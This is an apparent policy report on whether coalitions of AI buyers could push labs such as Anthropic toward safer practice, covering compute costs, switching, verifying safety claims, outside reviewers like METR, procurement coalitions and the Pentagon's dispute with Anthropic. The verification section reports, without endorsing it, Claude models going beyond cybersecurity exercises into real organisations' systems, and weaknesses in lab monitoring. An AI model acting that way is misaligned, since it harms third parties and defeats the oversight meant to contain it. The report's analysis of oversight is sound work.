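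Anthropic was short of capacity in autumn 2026, though perhaps not short enough to resell everything that departing customers would free up. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computers rented at short notice, which cost it significantly more than its long-term contracts. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who expects data centre delays to force the company to choose between limiting usage, putting off new customers and paying more for computers elsewhere. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

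New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). This suggests buyers have some leverage, because a company with a long queue of customers has little reason to offer discounts, although the new prices may also reflect newer models being cheaper to run.

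Scarcity also lowers the margin on a lost sale, because the lab can give up its most expensive computers first when a customer leaves. If those cost three times as much as the rest, serving a dollar of sales on them costs 45 cents, and the margin falls from 85% to 55%. The threat from the 100 customers is then worth only $11 million.

When a customer leaves, the lab can also use the freed computers itself. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models, four times what it spent on serving customers. Losing a customer could therefore help it train its next model sooner.

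Anthropic's spending commitments would strengthen buyers' position if demand weakened. The company has promised to pay about $895 billion for computing, mostly over the next two decades, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from September 2026. Kahn notes that it owes much of this money however little its customers use. Many of those customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract, about two months of sales at Sacra's estimate of its October rate.

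If a customer left during a slump, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers that had served them, so nearly every lost dollar would come out of its profit. Some of its computing contracts are flexible, however. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

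### How easily a company can switch

A company can swap one renewable megawatt-hour for another without changing anything in its offices. But AI models differ in what they do well, what they cost and how they respond to the same instructions, so a company that switches labs has to retest its software.

Sacra reports that businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models, which would make it easier to leave a lab.

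Cost is another reason for buyers to switch. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That is as much as 50 of the customers in the example spend in a year. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

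PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a better rival model will not displace Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because customers have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software. It argues that switching costs last, while a lead on performance tests fades within six to 12 months. This is more convincing for large companies than for a start-up that calls a model through a programming interface. Anthropic is also offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such a customer can't threaten to leave until the contract ends, so it has the most influence just before it signs.

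Switching costs also make a threat to leave less credible. If a company that spends $10 million a year with a lab needs $2 million to adapt and retest its software, leaving costs it a fifth of its annual bill. Each coalition member therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting the others leave first.

Easy switching also has a drawback for the coalition, because customers come and go so often that a lab may not notice a protest among ordinary departures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's difficult third quarter to problems with its models' relative quality and an impressive new model from OpenAI. Customers who leave over safety might also come back for the next good release. If they stayed away for six months instead of two years, the $136 million threat would shrink to $34 million.

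### Open-weight models as an exit

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer therefore cannot raise the price or cut customers off. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Sacra reports that American companies host the newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States without keeping customers' data, which answers some of the worries a business might have about a Chinese model.

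Open-weight models make it more believable that customers would leave over price, but switching to them is a poor threat for a coalition that wants safer AI. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model or watch for misuse, and users can remove its safeguards. If a company leaves Anthropic because it wants more outside testing, then moves to an open-weight model whose developer did less testing, it has made its supply chain worse by its own standard.

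Open-weight developers could meet a demand for testing before release, and a coalition could accept those that did. It would still need at least one supplier that met its rule and had a model good enough for its members' work. If every leading lab refused, members would have to use a weaker model or break their promise.

### Money that does not come from customers

Unlike wind-farm developers, labs don't need a long-term customer to raise money. Investors fund them on expected future sales, so their ability to train a model doesn't depend on any single customer signing a contract. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Its IPO then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The five largest customers' yearly spending of $14.2 billion is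 small by comparison.

But losing customers also costs a lab's shareholders more than the formula suggests, because investors value the lab at a multiple of its revenue. Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, nearly 19 times its annualised revenue. At that ratio, permanently losing $1 billion in annual sales would cost shareholders about $19 billion. A public departure by well-known companies could therefore worry a lab even if it earned little from them. The effect is smaller if other customers replace them.

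Google has less to fear from customers who leave its Gemini models, because it can pay for AI research from its other businesses.

### Electricity buyers that also sell AI

Some of the companies with the most experience of clean-energy pledges earn money when labs sell more. Google develops its own models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's. Anthropic owes the three at least $269 billion for computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). All three have invested in Anthropic, as has the chip designer Nvidia (Fortune 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

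These investors can't simply outvote Anthropic's management, because its strategic business partners are the main holders of a nonvoting class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They have more influence as hosts and resellers. Amazon could, for example, refuse to offer any model on its cloud without an outside test. It would give up its share of the sales of any Anthropic model it refused, and customers would have to find another way to buy that model.

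A host that also makes a rival model creates a legal problem if it helps organise a buyer coalition. X's case against advertisers failed partly because none of X's competitors had organised the boycott. That defence would be much harder to make if Google helped organise customers against Anthropic.

### What large customers could win

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. It argues that purchasing standards, audits and insurance can push companies towards safer AI, but does not claim that markets alone can protect the public. The indemnities are encouraging evidence that customers have bargaining power, but they protect the customers who ask for them. Buyers would probably push less hard for measures that mainly protect other people.

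The measures that would do most to limit a lab's risks may also be the most expensive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company plans to use its AI to speed up its AI research, and that it warns it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. If he is right, a month's delay could cost it far more than the $240 million in the example, because a lab that falls behind loses customers who never joined the coalition.

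Some safety measures also directly reduce a lab's sales. EconoTimes reports that customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A coalition that asked for stricter enforcement could be asking the lab to give up more revenue than the coalition brings in.

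Anthropic's owners could give up that profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They could accept a measure that fails the profit test, or they might have planned to adopt it anyway, in which case it would not be additional.

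On these figures, large customers have a good chance of getting a lab to adopt measures that cost tens of millions of dollars, such as outside testing, when the lab has computers to spare. They have little chance of delaying a new model for months unless the very largest customers act together or demand for AI falls. The largest customers may be the hardest to recruit, because a company that spends billions of dollars a year on one lab's models has probably built much of its business around them and would suffer most if it had to leave.

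## What a buyer can verify about an AI lab's safety practices

If a group of customers persuades a lab to let outside experts test every model before release, the customers still have to find out whether the tests took place, how thorough they were and whether the lab acted on the results. Clean-energy purchases are easier to verify because a registry issues one certificate for each metered megawatt-hour. Safety has no agreed unit, so two labs' test results can't be added together, and even a thousand hours of testing can miss the one behaviour that matters.

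AI buyers also lack independent test laboratories. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 technology pilots that Royall's team ran for San Antonio. Image classifiers and similar tools that vendors had trained on closed campuses elsewhere often failed on the city's streets. Cities can rely on accredited laboratories and certificates when they buy water-treatment chemicals or emergency equipment, but she found no equivalent for AI.

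### The product and the lab behind it

Some safety questions are about the product a customer buys, and others are about the lab's overall conduct. The table shows who can check each kind.

| Question | Concerns | Best evidence a buyer can get |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong on our work? | Product | The buyer's own tests |
| What happens to our files? | Product | Contract terms and an accountant's report on the lab's data controls |
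| Do the misuse filters work? | Product | Some tests of its own, and the lab's figures for rare failures |
| How did the lab train the model? | Lab | The lab's reports, and reviewers with inside access |
| How does the lab use models it has not released? | Lab | The same |
| Could someone steal the model? | Lab | Very little in public |

A buyer's own tests work well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible:

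p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%. A company that sends it a million requests a month might then see 3,000 failures a month. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

A small sample of tests can easily mislead a buyer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of missing this behaviour. The exercise also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic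 puts on its generally released models, so the result describes the underlying model. A customer who tests the finished product is testing the model and its safeguards together, and can't tell which of them prevented a failure.

A lab's conduct is not part of the product a customer receives, although it may matter more than the product to everyone else. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers such unreleased models, and much of its argument concerns what they might do inside the company. Claude models also got into other organisations' real systems four times, during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A law firm using Claude to summarise contracts in the same months would have noticed nothing unusual.

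### What a lab's own documents prove

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran on the model and their results. It is good evidence that the lab ran those tests, because a false account would be a serious risk for a company with investors and regulators. But the lab chose the tests and decided which results to include. Two labs' cards are also hard to compare, since a lower failure rate may only mean that the lab asked easier questions.

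In a safety framework, a lab states which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The lab can change this framework, just as a company can change its RE100 target. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

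A lab's safety framework is a weak basis for a purchase because the lab can revise it, though that flexibility may be reasonable in a field that changes this fast. If a three-year contract requires a lab to follow "its safety framework", the lab can satisfy the clause by rewriting the framework. A contract that names the version and date would at least oblige the lab to tell the customer about a change.

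Some documents also disclose the lab's failures. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses that one of the company's misuse classifiers, the software that screens requests for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but customers who had relied on the earlier rating had no way to discover the gap themselves.

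Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, adds an outside check on a lab's procedures but not on their results. An auditor checks whether the company has policies, assesses its risks and corrects faults. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and the standard sets no limit on what a model may do. Two labs that follow their own procedures could both be certified even if one would release a model that the other considered too dangerous. Buyers can still use the certificate to exclude suppliers that have no procedures at all.

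### Scoring labs against their promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company earned a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average score for model weight security was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero in that category.

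The study measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it also scores zero. That score is fair for the purposes of a buyer, who can't verify undisclosed security, but it doesn't show that the company's model weights are easy to steal. Labs have some reason to keep the details of their defences private.

An overall score can also hide the failure a buyer cares about most. If a coalition accepts any lab that scores at least 60% across eight equally weighted commitments, a lab with full marks on six and zero on security and outside testing would pass with 75%. Requiring a minimum score on each commitment would prevent this.

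The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Royall suggests as a possible standard for public purchasing, scores AI developers on 100 indicators. Its average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the indicators by then, so the fall is not due only to labs becoming more secretive. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. IBM's models are much less capable than those of the leading labs, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

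Scores go out of date quickly. The 2025 study of the White House commitments came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework and before six companies accepted new commitments in September 2026. Buyers can still apply the same kind of rubric to each lab's current documents, but the study's ranking is too old to use for choosing a supplier.

### How far an outside reviewer could go

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has seen evidence from Anthropic that no ordinary customer could get. Early in 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic sent a revised report three weeks after the first version, which METR also reviewed.

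In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was low, and expected the company to revise the text. Anthropic had already published both reports that METR expected it to correct, so customers could have relied on the original arguments in the meantime.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

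The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

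An outside reviewer's agreement that the risk is low may not hold for the next model if the low risk depends on the current model's limited ability. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, and the review came out 14 weeks later, when Anthropic had already released newer models. A customer with a three-year contract would need a new review for each major model.

Anthropic widened METR's access that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees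 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing.

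The October review was published without redactions but used far less private evidence than the November assessment, which could publish little of what mattered most. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Tomei and colleagues describe audits as a way to examine risks without exposing a company's technology to competitors. But a buyer who can't see the evidence has to decide how much to trust the reviewer.

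METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. A buyer could not have learned either finding from using the product.

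Preparing for outside review can also expose problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling records for METR in August, the company noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. An outside reviewer with only the July summary would not have known about it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

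Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. The published disagreements are decent evidence that these ties have not silenced METR, but a reviewer who depends on the lab's permission can still lose access after an unwelcome finding.

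Buyers would also need comparable evidence from several labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* began to provide it with a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies took part during the same month, which makes their results easier to compare than four separate system cards.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks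 that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the ones in the table. The dates are from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

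| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own group to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

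The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the December dates do not commit the companies to publishing the findings. The companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check against at first.

Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much broader or vaguer job. An auditor could find that a lab follows all its controls even if those controls are weak. Until the companies share a detailed standard, clean audits of two labs may mean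 different things.

Buyers can still use the deadlines by asking each lab, from January, who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine, whether the auditor can publish its findings without the lab's approval, and whether it earns other money from the lab. Anthropic already works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. A consultancy that also helps clients adopt AI could still have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

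Hiring an outside evaluator adds little for Anthropic, because METR had already been reviewing its risk reports for about a year. The pledge could change more at a signatory that had no outside reviewer. Amazon and Microsoft are not signatories, so a customer that buys Claude through them would have to ask Anthropic for the audit or require its reseller to get it.

Large customers could ask to see an auditor's full findings under a confidentiality agreement, as companies already do with suppliers' security reports. A company that signs a contract in January 2027 should be able to learn who the auditor is, but probably won't be able to see the auditor's opinion yet. The company could make renewal depend on seeing it.

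## What buyers have asked of AI labs so far

A customer can ask to see an auditor's findings, but the supplier may refuse. In 2023, companies hesitated to answer when the city of San José, California, asked how their products handled privacy and data. Staff in other public agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November to work on the problem together, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*.

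The group became the GovAI Coalition, which mostly represents American cities, counties and states. It grew from more than 150 agencies in March 2024 to over 300 that December and over 600 by April 2026.

### The GovAI Coalition's 23 questions

The coalition writes documents that any public agency can copy. They include a model AI policy, an incident response plan and a vendor agreement (City of San José). The best known is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how a supplier built its system, what data it used and how well the system performs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers the FactSheet and the coalition's standard contract clauses the two most important documents for purchasing. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a shared registry, so a small town can look up a product that a larger city has already asked about.

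*The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that members struggled to get suppliers to fill in the form when they asked alone and had more success as a group. Suppliers benefit too, because answering one set of questions is easier than answering hundreds. Some attend the coalition's weekly meetings, mostly to listen. San José had already tried asking alone, so the coalition probably persuaded suppliers to answer when they otherwise would not have.

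Many of the answers contain little information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Sixteen suppliers got the top score for explaining their product's purpose, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

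Another supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". At that accuracy, a chatbot that answered 10,000 questions a month from residents would get 1,000 wrong. A city can't rely on that estimate without knowing whether the test questions resembled the ones its residents ask.

Suppliers told the researchers that competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws. Many also treated the form as free advertising, since the registry is public. The coalition's reviewers mainly check forms for completeness rather than accuracy. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which makes their criticism more credible.

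A supplier that used the form to praise its product would probably have published the same claims anyway. The coalition most needed the answers that suppliers left out. Kuehnert and colleagues scored what suppliers disclosed, so their results don't show whether any supplier accepted the coalition's contract terms or changed its product. They recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits and trials to judge quality. One city privacy specialist said a supplier had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the form as a "gotcha".

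The coalition also has little direct contact with AI labs. Eight of the nine supplier representatives in the study worked for companies with 50 or fewer people. Many such companies build their products on a lab's model and can't describe its training data because the lab hasn't disclosed it. The FactSheet's questions reach the lab only if the supplier passes them on, and a company that small has little power to insist on an answer.

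### Buying together

San Antonio tried to do more than ask questions. Royall and her team added responsible-AI requirements to the city's larger purchases, but quickly found that one city lacked the leverage to make them work. She proposes cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through one competitively bid contract. American cities already buy staplers and cloud services this way. By September 2025 the coalition's procurement committee was drafting shared contracts and looking for suitable products.

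If 50 cities that each spend $200,000 a year on a lab's models bought through one contract, it would be worth $10 million a year, about as much as the smallest of Anthropic's 250 largest customers spends. Sharma and Adler cite the $1.3 trillion that American state and local governments spent on purchases in 2019. But very little of that money buys AI, and what a city spends on other things, such as roads, gives it no influence over a lab. Sharma and Adler also acknowledge that large AI suppliers may still have more bargaining power than the buyers.

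The coalition commits to promoting "vendor accountability", but its stated commitments don't require members to reject a supplier that gives poor answers. RE100 members, by contrast, promise to buy only electricity that meets a shared rule. Members of a private coalition on the same model would buy AI only from labs that met stated safety conditions. As a step in that direction for public buyers, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed requiring vendors to complete a fact sheet to win or renew a state contract. More vendors would then complete the fact sheets, but someone would still have to check them.

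San José is using a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, according to Macasero. That sum would cover little product testing.

### Purchasing rules, insurers and consumers

The US government can write its demands into every contract it signs. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them to bar suppliers from training publicly available AI on agencies' private data without consent. That December, following an order from President Trump against "woke" AI, it told them to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither rule is mainly about the wider risks from a lab's models. The first probably changed little for the leading labs, which already promised not to train on business customers' data by default.

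The European Union has optional model clauses that public bodies can attach to contracts for AI systems, and an updated set came out in March 2025. The full version, for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, covers risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. It closely follows the Act, so it mostly commits suppliers to things the law will require anyway. The lighter version, for other systems, could add more because public bodies can use it to obtain safeguards that the law does not require.

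Before signing with a software supplier, companies often send a security questionnaire and ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant checks how the supplier protects data. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies also treat SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a sign of good basic practice. These checks are a reasonable way to protect a customer's files, but buyers learn very little from them about how a lab tests for dangerous abilities.

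Insurers affect AI labs indirectly, through the labs' customers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, began offering clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. A business with such a clause in its policy has a stronger reason to ask its AI supplier to cover its losses. The exclusion applies however safe the model is, so it doesn't directly reward labs for safety measures.

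Individual users can do little more than leave. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over political donations by OpenAI's president. OpenAI's revenue still rose nearly 50% in the third quarter. Some subscribers may have left because of the campaign, but too few to stop that growth, and company-wide revenue doesn't show how many.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

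In the best-documented dispute between an AI lab and a customer, the customer wanted fewer restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it restricts for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always banned two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

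The Pentagon worked under those terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

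Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. For example, officials may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and an AI model could combine such records for millions of people at once.

The Pentagon argued that military decisions belong to the government and that the law already limits them. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered at a December meeting to allow exceptions to its bans if the department called to ask for them in real time. A commander could hardly wait for a software company's permission in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any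 part in military decisions beyond limiting how its technology could be used.

Neither side could fully check the other. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce its bans, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* similarly objects to the Pentagon's wording because no lab can audit whether classified work is lawful. The Pentagon tested each new model before using it, but tests can miss rare behaviour.

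### The deadline and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

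On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. A few days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created that label in 2010 for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

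The $200 million agreement was worth about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic feared the ban on contractors could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

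A lab that cared only about profit would probably have dropped the two bans, since they brought in no obvious revenue and keeping them put billions at risk. Anthropic argued that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The refusal may also have helped it with customers and employees who shared its view, a benefit that a calculation of lost sales leaves out.

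In negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to drop most of its other restrictions, which it probably would not have done without being asked. But the two sides never signed the new terms.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
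|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 power over military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | No violation |
| Evidence of a risk | Too weak to justify the label | Enough to justify the exclusion |

The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude while the military was using it. It largely abandoned that argument in the California case, because Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also pointed out that the Pentagon was free to choose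 another supplier. Her ruling covered eight other agencies that had cut Anthropic off, according to MeriTalk.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" before delivery to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not the kind of risk the law covers.

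The majority's worry is hard to disprove, but it applies to every lab, because every lab shapes its model's behaviour in training and a buyer can't inspect everything the training did. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic as a reason to treat Claude differently. The two courts differ mainly on whether that distrust was reasonable or was a punishment for public criticism.

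On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

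Officials reported in June that the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, with little disruption, according to MeriTalk. But in April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a new model for defending computer systems, and news reports cited in Judge Lin's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were beginning to use it. An exceptional model seems to have given Anthropic some leverage even over a customer that had blacklisted it.

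### How the other labs responded

Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed before Anthropic's deadline to let the military use its model in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, criticising a rival that had just won the business, called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

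On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. Google's deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Reuters report in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

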